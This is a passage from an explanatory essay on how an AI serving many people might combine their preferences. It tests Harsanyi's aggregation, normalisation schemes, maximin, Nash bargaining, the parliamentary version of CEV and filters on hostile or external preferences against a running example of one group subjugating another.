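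Critics of Harsanyi can use cases like this against his premises. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries, because it depends only on people's prospects before the lottery is run. Others doubt that an overall ranking must obey the expected utility axioms.

### The weights

The theorem does not determine how large the weights should be. An AI that gave B's members a weight of 0.01, well short of the 0.3 they need in the mild case, would satisfy all three premises. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes the same point about an AI that serves everyone, which must maximise a weighted sum with *some* set of weights.

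That essay also notes that Harsanyi's original Pareto condition was weaker. It required only that the AI be indifferent between two options whenever every person is. This condition allows zero and even negative weights, so an AI that made everyone as badly off as possible would meet it.

Equal weights need a further premise, for example that the ranking should stay the same if people swapped places. Harsanyi did not think he needed one, according to *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. He held that the preferences of a rational, impartial person would match the average of everyone's utilities. In a second argument, he imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. In the running case, this observer's expected utility would be 6 from Equality, 4.6 from Rule in the mild case and 6.4 from Rule in the strong one. The observer would therefore choose Equality in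 the mild case and Rule in the strong one, which are also the options with the higher equal-weight sums.

A utilitarian can reply that the strong case is unrealistic. People who cannot choose their work, vote or leave lose most of what makes a life go well, while their rulers gain comforts they could mostly have obtained in other ways. If real losses are this much larger than real gains, Equality will have the higher sum. For that to happen in the strong case, B's members would have to lose more than 6 points each instead of 5, or A's members would have to gain less than about 3.3 each instead of 4.

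This reply is plausible for most historical forms of subjugation, but it depends on several facts that could change:

- The number of rulers matters. If 1,000 people rule over one and she loses five points, Rule has the higher total as soon as each ruler gains more than 0.005.
- The size of the possible gains matters too. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a sum would give it everything. Nebel points out that Harsanyi's premises do not by themselves imply that such a being is possible, since utilities might have an upper limit. A limit would stop a single monster from outweighing everyone, but it would not help the woman with 1,000 rulers.
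- The reply also depends on what counts as a gain. Harsanyi himself wanted to leave hostile preferences out of the sum, which would remove any part of A's gain that comes from the pleasure of command.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem, which gives each person's preferences a fixed weight, applies when people agree on how likely each result is. Critch and Russell show what changes when people disagree. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, each of whom values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but one is 90 per cent sure it will be red and the other is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement.

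No fixed pair of weights can produce it. A robot with roughly equal weights would always split the cake, and one with very unequal weights would always give it to the same person. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal AI must instead judge how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, updated on what the AI has observed. It must also multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person originally gave to those observations. If the cake is red, equal starting weights become 0.9 and 0.1. When people share the same beliefs, their weights all change by the same factor, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case. Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) contains an early version of the result, and Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* credits a 2018 version to Critch, Russell and Desai.

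The same mechanism can lead to subjugation in the mild case. Suppose B could also rule A, giving each ruler 7 and each subject 1. A's members are 90 per cent sure the next harvest will be good, and B's members are 90 per cent sure it will be bad. The AI offers to put A in charge after a good harvest and B in charge after a bad one. Each person expects (0.9 × 7) + (0.1 × 1) = 6.4, compared with 6 from Equality, so everyone accepts. After a good harvest, a member of B has one-ninth of the weight of a member of A, below the 0.3 B needs, so the AI imposes Rule.

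Critch and Russell have a good reason to want such arrangements, because two countries that cannot agree on a shared AI may race to build their own. Each will be more willing to share if it expects to do well by its own predictions. They add that such a contract could make negotiations more successful if the parties still uphold it once they know who has won. Under Rule, however, the losers could not withdraw even if they wanted to.

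Designers can avoid the bet by having the AI use one set of beliefs for everybody. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. Zuber (2015) finds that, for a wide class of ways of handling uncertainty, Harsanyi's result can be extended only if everyone, including the decision-maker, maximises expected utility with the same beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler adapt the Pareto condition and show that society's beliefs, like its utilities, are then a weighted combination of its members'. If an AI gave the two groups' beliefs equal weight, it would consider a good harvest 50 per cent likely. Each group could then expect only 4 from the bet, so the AI would keep Equality.

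### Putting people on one scale

A sum also requires the AI to know how one person's points compare with another's. Even before this comparison, Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to Harsanyi that scores derived from gambles may not measure how well a person's life is going. Suppose that well-being is the square root of a person's score, so that each extra point adds less well-being than the last. Everyone's ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but in the strong case Equality now has a total of about 245 and Rule about 230, so a system that maximizes the sum chooses Equality. Greaves replies on Harsanyi's behalf that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, and that using gambles to give it one was a reasonable choice. If she is right, choosing a scale is partly a matter of definition, but whether the system subjugates B still depends on that definition.

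Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose ways to put people's scores on a common scale when no natural one is available. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they also intend their methods for comparisons between people. They aim to give everyone "equal say", so that nobody has more influence merely because her numbers are larger. An older method, range normalisation, rescales everyone's scores so that the gap between best and worst is the same for each person. They tentatively prefer variance normalisation, which equalises how widely each person's scores spread around their average.

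One of their arguments is geometric. A person's scores for *n* options are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. People who score every option the same have no influence on the choice, and their points lie on a straight line. The further a person's point is from this line, the more influence that person has. The ordinary distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's scores, which is the square root of the variance, so people whose scores have equal variance have equal influence.

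If the system normalises over Equality and Rule alone, everyone has the same gap between the two outcomes, whichever normalisation method it uses. Adding the scores then gives the same result as a majority vote, and Rule wins in both cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend normalising over all the choices that might arise, so that some decisions can matter more to one person than to another.

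This broader version leads to a different problem. Cederborg imagines a man named Bob who wants exactly one option, a successor AI of his own design with complete control, and considers all others equally worthless. Most people have many options that are nearly the best for them and many that are nearly the worst. The effect of variance normalisation on Bob can be worked out in a few steps, if there are *N* options and each counts equally:

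1. Bob gives 1 to his option and 0 to the other *N* − 1. His average is 1/*N*, and his variance is (*N* − 1)/*N*².
2. Dividing his scores by the standard deviation, √(*N* − 1)/*N*, makes the gap between his option and any other *N*/√(*N* − 1). For large *N* this is about √*N*.
3. Someone who gives 1 to half the options and 0 to the rest has a standard deviation of 1/2, so the gap between her good and bad options is 2.
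4. Suppose that 8 billion such people all dislike Bob's option and all like some rival option. Choosing Bob's over the rival costs them 16 billion points in total.
5. Bob outvotes them when √*N* is greater than 16 billion, which means when *N* is greater than 2.56 × 10²⁰.

This is a huge number, but 68 separate yes-or-no decisions can be combined in more ways than that, and a powerful AI would face far more than 68. Cederborg notes that Bob also wins under two other methods that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider, one that equalises the average difference between pairs of options and one that equalises the average distance from the median option. Under both, Bob needs far fewer options to win than under variance normalisation.

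| Quantity made equal | Bob's gap | Gap for someone who likes half the options | Options needed for Bob to outvote 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |
| Variance | about √*N* | 2 | 2.56 × 10²⁰ |
| Average difference between pairs | about *N*/2 | about 2 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Average distance from the median | *N* | 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Range normalisation stops Bob, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it because it gives too much influence to a view that sorts everything into two classes. In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second theory as that agony is on the first. So she must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

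The result for Bob depends on how the designers count options. If they group similar options together and Bob's group makes up a millionth of the total, his gap falls to about 1,000 and he can outvote only about 500 people. This treats him as wanting the whole group when he wants only one option in it, but that may be acceptable if it keeps everyone else safe. Hardly anyone has preferences like Bob's, but one such person among 8 billion would be enough to cause the problem. Other people could also pretend to have them if the AI relied on their reports. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation that is Pareto-optimal and not a dictatorship is vulnerable to lying.

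### Maximin

Maximin ranks outcomes by the score of the worst-off person in each. John Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose by this standard. Harsanyi's observer is in a similar position but maximizes expected utility, and so accepts Rule in the strong case. The lowest score is 6 under Equality and 1 under either version of Rule, so maximin ranks Equality higher in both cases.

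| Procedure | Mild case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Rule (60 votes to 40) | Rule (60 votes to 40) |
| Sum with equal weights | Equality (600 against 460) | Rule (640 against 600) |
| Sum after normalising over these two outcomes | Rule (equal gaps, 60 people against 40) | Rule (equal gaps, 60 people against 40) |
| Maximin | Equality (lowest score 6 against 1) | Equality (lowest score 6 against 1) |

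Maximin also relies on comparisons between people, but it compares how well off they are rather than how much they gain or lose. Multiplying B's scores by ten would leave its members' preferences unchanged, but the lowest score would then be A's 6 under Equality and at least 7 under Rule, so maximin would choose Rule in both cases.

Even with agreed scores, maximin protects B only while nobody is worse off under Equality than B would be under Rule. Suppose one member of A has a painful illness and scores 0.5 under Equality. Under Rule, A can use B's labour to pay for a treatment that raises her score to 3. The lowest score is then 0.5 under Equality and 1 under Rule. Maximin therefore selects Rule, and 40 people lose their freedom so that one person can have the treatment.

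## Bargaining, unanimity and the fallback point

Votes, sums and maximin all let an AI system impose a result on people who lose by it. Designers could instead have the parties bargain and let the system carry out only what everyone accepts. Each party then refuses any proposal that is worse for it than its fallback point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. This gives B's members a veto over Rule, but they will use it only if Rule would leave them worse off than having no agreement.

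### The Nash bargaining solution

Several proposals may beat the fallback for everyone, so the parties also need a way to choose among them. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known one in 1950. If party *i* scores *uᵢ* under a proposal and *dᵢ* at the fallback, its gain is *uᵢ* − *dᵢ*. Among the proposals that leave nobody below the fallback, Nash's solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

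(*u₁* − *d₁*) × (*u₂* − *d₂*) × … × (*uₙ* − *dₙ*)

Suppose two people can divide ten points. If both would get 0 without a deal, the product of their gains is largest when each gets 5. If the first would get 4 without a deal and the second 0, they have only six points to gain. Splitting those equally leaves the first person with 7 and the second with 3, and the first gets more only because she needs the deal less.

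Unlike a sum, the product does not require comparing one person's points with another's. If we multiplied all of B's scores by ten, including the fallback score, every proposal's product would also be multiplied by ten, so the choice would stay the same.

In the strong case, suppose everyone gets 0 if the talks fail. The product for Equality is 6¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, and for Rule it is 10⁶⁰ × 1⁴⁰, or 10⁶⁰. Equality wins, although Rule had the higher sum. For Rule to win on the product, each member of A would have to score more than about 19.8 under it. To win on the sum, they would each need more than about 9.3.

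This protection is weaker if the parties can also agree on lotteries, as Nash allowed. The largest product then comes from a lottery with a 12 per cent chance of Rule. Under this lottery, each member of A has an expected score of 6.48 and each member of B has 5.4. Both scores are still above 0, so nobody vetoes it.

The result also changes if A can do well without a deal. Suppose that failed talks would lead to a fight that left A's members with 5 and B's with 0. Equality then gives A's members a gain of only 1 each, and its product is 1⁶⁰ × 6⁴⁰, or about 10³¹. The product for Rule is 5⁶⁰ × 1⁴⁰, or about 10⁴². The formula therefore selects Rule, and B's members accept subjugation because it is slightly better than losing the fight.

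| What happens without an agreement | Fallback scores (A, B) | Result in the strong case, without lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets nothing | 0, 0 | Equality |
| A wins a fight | 5, 0 | Rule |
| The society stays at Equality | 6, 6 | Equality, because B rejects Rule |
| The society stays under Rule | 10, 1 | Rule, because A rejects Equality |

### A parliament of delegates

CEV also needs a fallback, because people's extrapolated wishes may conflict. The version on Arbital refers to a model in which delegates bargain in an imaginary parliament. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, described this parliament as a guide for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns it, and the delegates bargain over various issues and then vote. Someone who assigns 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per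 cent to utilitarianism might donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

With an ordinary vote, the egoist delegates would have no reason to concede even that much, since they could win everything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. The parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, tentatively prefer a real lottery with these chances, partly because it prevents a majority from always getting its way.

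The parliamentary version of CEV replaces the moral theories with people:

1. The AI extrapolates each living person's wishes and gives each person a delegate to represent them.
2. The delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, has them take a single vote on which successor AI to build. With separate votes on separate decisions, the AI could end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.
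3. Each delegate expects a randomly drawn vote to decide. Without a deal, each delegate would vote for its own person's favourite outcome, so a person's fallback is the average of what they would get with each person in turn as dictator. This is the random-dictator baseline.
4. The delegates agree on compromises that beat this fallback and vote for them.

The random draw can protect a minority. Suppose that in the mild case B could also rule A, with each ruler getting 7 and each subject 1. The fallback is then (0.6 × 7) + (0.4 × 1) = 4.6 for a member of A and (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 7) = 3.4 for a member of B. Equality gives everyone 6, so they all accept it, whereas a majority vote would impose Rule.

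In the strong case, the fallbacks rise to 6.4 for A and 4.6 for B, so A rejects Equality. Both groups would accept a lottery between Equality and rule by A if A's chance of ruling were between 10 and 28 per cent. A's members give up some of their power to be certain that B won't rule them, but the agreement may still end in B's subjugation.

### How hostile wishes gain bargaining power

Cederborg found a more serious problem with this parliament, which arises even if every delegate represents its person perfectly. In his example, a small group of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and believe that an AI ought to hurt heretics as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for maximum punishment unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates expect a random draw, so they think even a few votes for maximum punishment make it a real danger.

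The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates can therefore offer to vote for the lesser punishment, and will do so if guaranteeing it is better for their people than risking the maximum. Cederborg argues that the lesser punishment could still be horrific, because a sufficiently capable AI could always devise a far worse alternative.

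The fanatics don't have to threaten anyone. Someone who sincerely wants to harm others would do so if drawn as dictator, so everyone else has a reason to make concessions to prevent it. Pretending to want harm would gain nothing, since the delegates act on what people really want. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer. The more harm Bill wants to do, the larger the concession he can ask for.

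Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023. In his example, 1 per cent of people would create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Call Heaven +1, Hell −100, and an outcome worth nothing 0. If the other 99 per cent all want Heaven, the fallback for each of them is:

(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The other 99 per cent would therefore accept an outcome worth 0, in which the 1 per cent use all the world's resources as they like in exchange for not creating Hell. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who cannot reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

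In general, if a fraction *p* of people would create an outcome worth −*h* to the rest, the fallback for the rest is (1 − *p*) − *ph*. It reaches zero when *h* equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 when *p* is 1 per cent. A review of Cederborg's post suggests a smaller example with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Since *p* is 20 per cent, the other four would give up all their cake if a spanking were more than four times as bad as cake is good. For a single hostile person among 8 billion to bring the fallback to zero, the outcome would have to be about 8 billion times as bad as Heaven is good.

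These figures show the worst deal the others would accept, but the deal they get depends on how the delegates bargain. Suppose that control of all resources is worth 1 to anyone who has it, that a share is worth proportionally less, and that the hostile people also value Hell at 1. Among 100 people, one of them hostile, the Nash product gives the hostile person 2 per cent of the resources, compared with 1 per cent if he could not hurt anybody. If the other 99 bargain with him as a single party, he gets 51 per cent. Yudkowsky's claim that the hostile minority could take everything is therefore too strong for some bargaining rules, at least with his numbers. But even when all 100 bargain separately, the hostile person gets everything if Hell is 9,900 times as bad as Heaven is good.

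In Bostrom's version, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so 1 per cent of the delegates could never impose Hell on a united 99 per cent. The others make concessions to avoid that outcome only because their delegates wrongly expect a random draw. If the parliament did use a lottery, the outcome would be possible.

The random draw causes less trouble in Bostrom's original setting because the moral theories a person finds plausible rarely count an outcome as better because other theories rate it as worse. Cederborg points out that, in principle, a theory that did so would dominate Bostrom's parliament too. Among billions of people, some will almost certainly want others to suffer, so a method that is fairly safe for settling one person's moral doubts can be dangerous for settling conflicts between people.

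### Replies about what people would want

One commenter on Cederborg's posts compared the problem to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast loss determines a decision, and suggested that people's utilities are bounded. If the lesser punishment already brought the heretics close to the lowest possible utility, they would gain almost nothing by agreeing to it, and their delegates would refuse. Cederborg answered that a fanatic share of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is not a tiny probability. He also expected that an AI using all its ingenuity would find something much worse than the lesser punishment.

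A limit on utilities helps only if it is tight. Yudkowsky's example already works with a limit of −100. If nothing could be worse than −1, the fallback for the 99 per cent would be 0.98, and they would give up at most 2 per cent of the value of Heaven. With a limit of −1,000, their fallback would be −9.01, and they would accept outcomes far worse than nothing. The designers would need a reason to believe that people's real preferences have a tight limit, since imposing one would ignore part of how strongly people want to avoid torture.

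Another reply is that extrapolation would remove such wishes. The fanatics might learn, for example, that their ideas about heresy rest on false beliefs. Much cruelty depends on false beliefs, so extrapolation may well shrink the hostile group. But Cederborg's fanatics hold punishment as a moral principle, and he sees no reason to think new facts must change it. He also warns against designing the extrapolation to make such people harmless, because this could have side effects on everyone else's wishes.

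Nobody can test either prediction, since nobody has extrapolated a person's wishes in this sense. With a random draw, the danger depends on how many hostile people remain and how much harm they want to do, so removing most of them would reduce it. A designer relying on this would still have to explain what would happen if a few remained.

### Removing the random draw

One way to remove the fanatics' advantage is to tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. A tiny group could then no longer create a risk of Hell, so nobody would have to make concessions to stop it from doing so. But as Cederborg points out, this restores majority rule, so in the running case A's 60 delegates would have no reason to accept Equality in either version.

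Because a small group might win the draw, it both protects minorities and empowers their most hostile members. A voting threshold of 70 per cent, for example, would stop A from imposing Rule by itself, but the designers would again have to choose a fallback, this time for when no proposal reaches the threshold.

### Allowing only Pareto improvements

Another proposal keeps the random draw but lets the delegates vote only for Pareto improvements on a world without the AI. The fanatics could not vote for Hell, because it would leave its victims worse off than if nobody had built the AI. Cederborg objects that in a large population every possible action leaves someone worse off, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on.

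One commenter doubted this and gave an example with nine heretics, one fanatic and a machine that can make 20 pieces of cake. The fanatic gains one point for each piece he gets and loses one for each piece a heretic gets. If he gets 11 pieces and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 points and each heretic gains one. This is a Pareto improvement, so a hostile person doesn't automatically leave the group without options. But the fanatic gets 11 times as much cake as anyone else, partly to compensate him for disliking the others' good fortune.

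Cederborg replied that some people will not accept compensation. Suppose a man believes that any powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. If even one heretic refuses to be punished, no action by the AI can satisfy them both, so these two people among billions are enough to eliminate every option, however many it has. This argument requires much less hostility than the one about Hell, where the size of the hostile group matters.

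The commenter eventually accepted that the argument holds when proposals are compared with a world without the AI, but suggested comparing them instead with a world in which the AI exists and does nothing. The man could then no longer reject a proposal merely because an unethical AI exists, because the AI exists in both worlds. Cederborg answered that someone else might not see an inactive AI as being in charge, and would object only once it acted. The commenter found this second person less convincing.

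It is hard to be sure that such a person exists, especially after extrapolation. But this method gives everyone a veto over anything they care about, including how other people live, so the outcome for all of humanity depends on there not being even one. If no proposal passes, the AI does nothing. That would be safer than Hell, but it would leave people who are already under someone else's control in that position.

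### Choosing a fairer fallback

Taking the status quo as the fallback has the same drawback. If the society already lives under Rule, A's members score 10 in the strong case and will not accept the 6 they would get under Equality. Even if people could transfer points, B's members would gain 200 points in total from Equality and A's would lose 240, so B could not compensate A. The status quo does have practical advantages as a fallback, since everybody knows roughly what they have now and nobody needs to fear that the AI will make them worse off.

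In the mild case, B would gain 200 points and A would lose only 60. If transfers were possible, each member of B could give up 1.5 points to bring A back up to 7 and still have a score of 4.5. Everyone would accept this, but the subjugated group would have to compensate the group that took away its freedom in order to get it back.

The designers could instead measure every proposal against Equality, whatever the society is like when they switch the system on. B's members would then reject Rule however much A gained, and A could not demand compensation for giving up Rule. Similarly, under a no-harm fallback, the randomly drawn person may make only choices that hurt nobody else. In Yudkowsky's example, the hostile 1 per cent could still use the resources as they liked if drawn, but could not create Hell. The fallback would be worth 0.99 to everyone else, so they would concede at most 1 per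 cent of the value of Heaven.

Both fallbacks work well in these examples because the designers have already decided that A is not entitled to rule B and that the fanatics are not entitled to hurt heretics. A's members might reply that losing their position harms them, and the fanatics might reply that letting heretics go unpunished is wrong in itself. Cederborg's remedy also requires a moral judgement, since it gives people a say over which preferences about them count. The parties cannot avoid such judgements by bargaining over the fallback first, because they would need another fallback in case those talks failed.

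## Leaving out preferences to harm or rule others

The hostile minority in the parliament of delegates won concessions only because its wish to hurt people counted like any other. Designers could instead have the AI system filter out such wishes before it combines the remaining preferences by a vote, a sum or a bargain. Everyone still has standing, but the system no longer counts everything each person wants. Goodin (2010) calls this an input filter in *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in 1986. Rights usually work as output filters, which block certain outcomes whatever people want.

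*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses an example by Amartya Sen that shows why designers might want an input filter. A government makes one person better off at another's expense. In one version, it moves money from the richer person to the poorer one. In the other, it lets the person who gains torture the other for pleasure. Sen sets the numbers so that each person has the same utility in both versions. A system that compares outcomes only by these utilities must therefore treat the redistribution and the torture as equally good.

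Some utilitarians reply that real hatred is never strong enough to matter. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that even weak hatred, added up, will favour persecution if there are enough persecutors for each victim. If the system counted hatred at a tenth of its strength, persecution would need ten times as many supporters but could still win. Chang therefore wants the filter to remove these preferences entirely. He also thinks less extreme cases are quite realistic, such as a close decision about segregation or immigration in which racist preferences determine the outcome.

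### Hostile preferences

In 1977 Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, argued for excluding "antisocial" preferences from the sum. His examples, as Chang reports, were sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Harsanyi thought that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, which cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, and his wishes for food and shelter still count, but preferences that come from the hostile part of his personality do not.

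Harsanyi also corrected for mistakes by counting people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This correction removes hateful preferences that depend on a false belief. Excluding antisocial preferences then removes the hateful preferences that remain, such as those of Cederborg's fanatics, who want to punish heretics on principle.

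Russell suggests something similar for AI in his slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, where he proposes to "zero out" preferences that show negative altruism. His examples are sadism, pride and envy. A simple formula shows what this would do. Suppose a person's utility is

*U* = *w* + *c* × *v*

where *w* is her own welfare, *v* is another person's welfare, and *c* is how much she cares about it. If *c* is positive, she is glad when the other person does well. If *c* is −0.5, a fall of 5 points in the other person's welfare adds 2.5 points to her utility. The proposal replaces every negative *c* with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Pride belongs on the list because a man who is proud of having the biggest house in the street is just as satisfied if his neighbours' houses shrink as if his own grows.

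Designers could also filter the human feedback used in training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists human preferences as a possible source of spite in AI systems and suggests removing feedback that could select for it. AI systems without spite might be easier for others to exploit, but the Center does not currently think this risk makes reducing spite a bad idea overall.

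The formula misses some wishes to rule. A master who enjoys giving orders may want his slaves to be healthy and content, which makes his *c* positive, but he still wants them under his command. A filter against subjugation therefore has to cover wishes to control others as well as wishes to harm them.

### All preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader filter. He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. His filter removes all external preferences, whether hostile, moral or kind. This sets every *c* in the formula to zero. It would also remove the master's wish to command, at least if command over others does not count as one of his own goods. Chang notes that Dworkin never says exactly what a good is, and that a broad enough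 definition would turn any external preference into a personal one.

Dworkin argues for leaving out external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get. He says adding up preferences is attractive because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If external preferences count, a person's chances of getting what she wants depend partly on how much other people respect or care about her. A Nazi's preference that Jews get less because they are Jews also contradicts the equal weighting that was the reason for counting his preferences.

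This reasoning also excludes sympathy, which can leave a subjugated group unprotected. In the strong case, suppose that five members of A care so much about B that they score Rule at 1 overall. Rule then totals (55 × 10) + (5 × 1) + (40 × 1) = 595, and Equality wins with 600. Dworkin's filter removes the five members' concern for B. If they would otherwise enjoy the same benefits as the rest of A, their scores under Rule rise to 10 and Rule wins by 640 to 600.

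Dworkin could answer that sympathy is unevenly spread. Suppose a second minority had the same interests as B but no friends in A. A system that counted sympathy would protect B and subjugate the second minority. Chang accepts this argument and points out that favouritism towards people like oneself can exclude a minority without malice. Harsanyi originally counted kind preferences but later endorsed the wider exclusion.

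Dworkin also wanted to exclude personal preferences that derive from external ones, such as an ascetic's preference to consume less so that others can have more. Chang thinks this goes too far. He cites Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's comparison of two opera singers, one who performs for the money and one who performs only because she also loves pleasing an audience. If the second singer's pleasure doesn't count, the system has a reason to keep her off the stage. Chang would count people's moral views and sympathies when these shape their own lives, and exclude them when people want to impose them on others.

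### Preferences about a particular person

Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes a different filter as a remedy for the parliament's failure. His example is a man named Steve, who is one of billions of people the AI serves. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

1. The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
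2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule applies to preferences about everyone else, so Steve gets no special treatment. Unlike Dworkin's filter, it counts preferences that come from sympathy. It excludes a benevolent master's wish to command, unless that wish qualifies as concern for his subjects or they would approve of counting it.

A fanatic's wish to torture Steve fails both conditions, so the fanatic's delegate cannot pursue it, and Steve's delegate has no reason to offer concessions to prevent it. In Yudkowsky's example of Hell, the rule would protect everyone else just as well as the no-harm fallback does. The rule also helps with the deadlock over Pareto improvements. A man who rejects every AI that fails to punish heretics could no longer block proposals on those grounds, because his preference is about the heretics.

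Cederborg offers the rule as one example from a large space of designs that meet a condition he also drew from the case of Dave's knuckles, that each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He thinks an AI that does what a group wants fails this condition, however its designers define what the group wants, because in a group of billions other people's wishes dominate every decision, including which preferences about Steve the AI adopts. The argument covers all versions of CEV, as well as an AI that follows majority votes, which Elon Musk once advocated. Cederborg thinks giving up on any AI that does what a group wants is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

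If a group voted to adopt Cederborg's rule, Steve would have his influence only as long as the others left the rule in place. This supports Cederborg's view that the rule has to be outside the group's control. Even a permanent rule would have a limited effect, because it governs which preferences the system counts, not what the system may do. Steve could still lose a great deal to people whose preferences are entirely about their own lives.

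### Exploitation without hostility

In Dworkin's own example, a state law school excludes Black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because he despises Black people, which is an external preference. He may also support it because it improves his chances of getting in. Chang explains that Dworkin classes this as a personal preference. The filter removes the first preference and keeps the second, although both favour the same segregated school.

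Rulers can likewise want their subjects' labour or land, or want to feel safe from them, without caring how the subjects fare. In the strong case, each member of A gains 4 points from Rule. Suppose 2.5 of these points come from ruling itself and 1.5 from the goods that B's labour provides. The filter lowers each member's score under Rule from 10 to 7.5. The total for Rule falls to (60 × 7.5) + (40 × 1) = 490, and Equality wins with 600. If all 4 points come from B's labour, the filter changes nothing, and Rule still wins by 640 to 600.

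| Points each member of A gains from ruling as such | A's score under Rule after the filter | Sum (Equality has 600) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Rule (640) | Rule (60 votes to 40) |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | Equality (490) | Rule (60 votes to 40) |
| 4 | 6 | Equality (400) | Equality (40 votes to 0, as A is indifferent) |

With a sum, the filter restores Equality if more than two-thirds of a point, a sixth of A's gain, comes from ruling as such. Many real rulers probably get at least that share of their gain from ruling as such, so the filter could make a considerable difference. It does much less with a majority vote, because A's members will still vote for Rule if it brings them any other benefit for themselves.

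The designers also need a way to divide A's 4 points. They could ask A's members about a third outcome, in which machines do all the work that B would do under Rule and B remains free. If a member scores this outcome at 7.5, the goods are worth 1.5 points to her and ruling is worth the other 2.5. This method assumes that the two benefits can be added together and that members answer honestly. A member who wants to rule B can claim that she would be just as happy with the machines, and if the machines are hypothetical, she loses nothing by lying.

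If the machines exist, the system can choose the third outcome. Its total is at least (60 × 7.5) + (40 × 6) = 690, more than Equality or Rule. A highly capable AI might often supply what people would otherwise get from forced labour, which would make this kind of exploitation less tempting. Land is harder to replace, since A may want the particular valley where B lives. Safety is also harder to replace, especially if A has mistreated B and now fears revenge.

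Cederborg's rule does not cover these cases, because it applies only to preferences about Steve. A wish for cheap cotton is not about anyone, so the rule would allow it even if Steve lost his freedom as a result, which he would hardly approve of. We could extend the rule to any preference whose satisfaction would affect him. It would then block A's wish for cheap goods produced by B's forced labour, but it would also block a wish for a new road if one resident objected to the noise. Among billions of people, someone would object to almost every wish, so the system could act on very few of them.

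### Concern and envy

Filters that keep kind preferences must tell them from hostile ones, but people who rule others often say they do it for their subjects' good. A's members might claim that B's members cannot manage their own affairs and need guidance. Under Cederborg's rule, a preference that counts as concern for a person's well-being does not need her approval. If the system accepted A's claim, the 2.5 points from ruling would count after all, and Rule would win by 640 to 600.

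Some of A's members may be sincere, so catching liars would not solve the problem. The designers could instead check whether satisfying a preference would make the other person better off by her own standards. A's wish to guide B's members would fail this check, because B's members score Rule at 1 and Equality at 6. But the check works only while B's members dislike their position. The designers could also require the other person's approval in every case, but then concern for small children would not count, because small children cannot give approval.

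The opposite mistake is to discard a sense of justice as if it were envy. Envy is pain at someone else's advantage, and people under another group's control are bound to notice that group's advantages. Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences also includes resentment, which we would expect a slave to feel towards a master. Suppose the filter removes the 2.5 points that each of A's members gets from ruling, leaving them a combined gain of 90 points. B's members lose 5 points each, or 200 in total. If the system discards more than 2.75 of each member's 5 points as envy or resentment, B's remaining loss is less than 90 and Rule wins. The filter would then have made subjugation easier by discounting the victims' objections.

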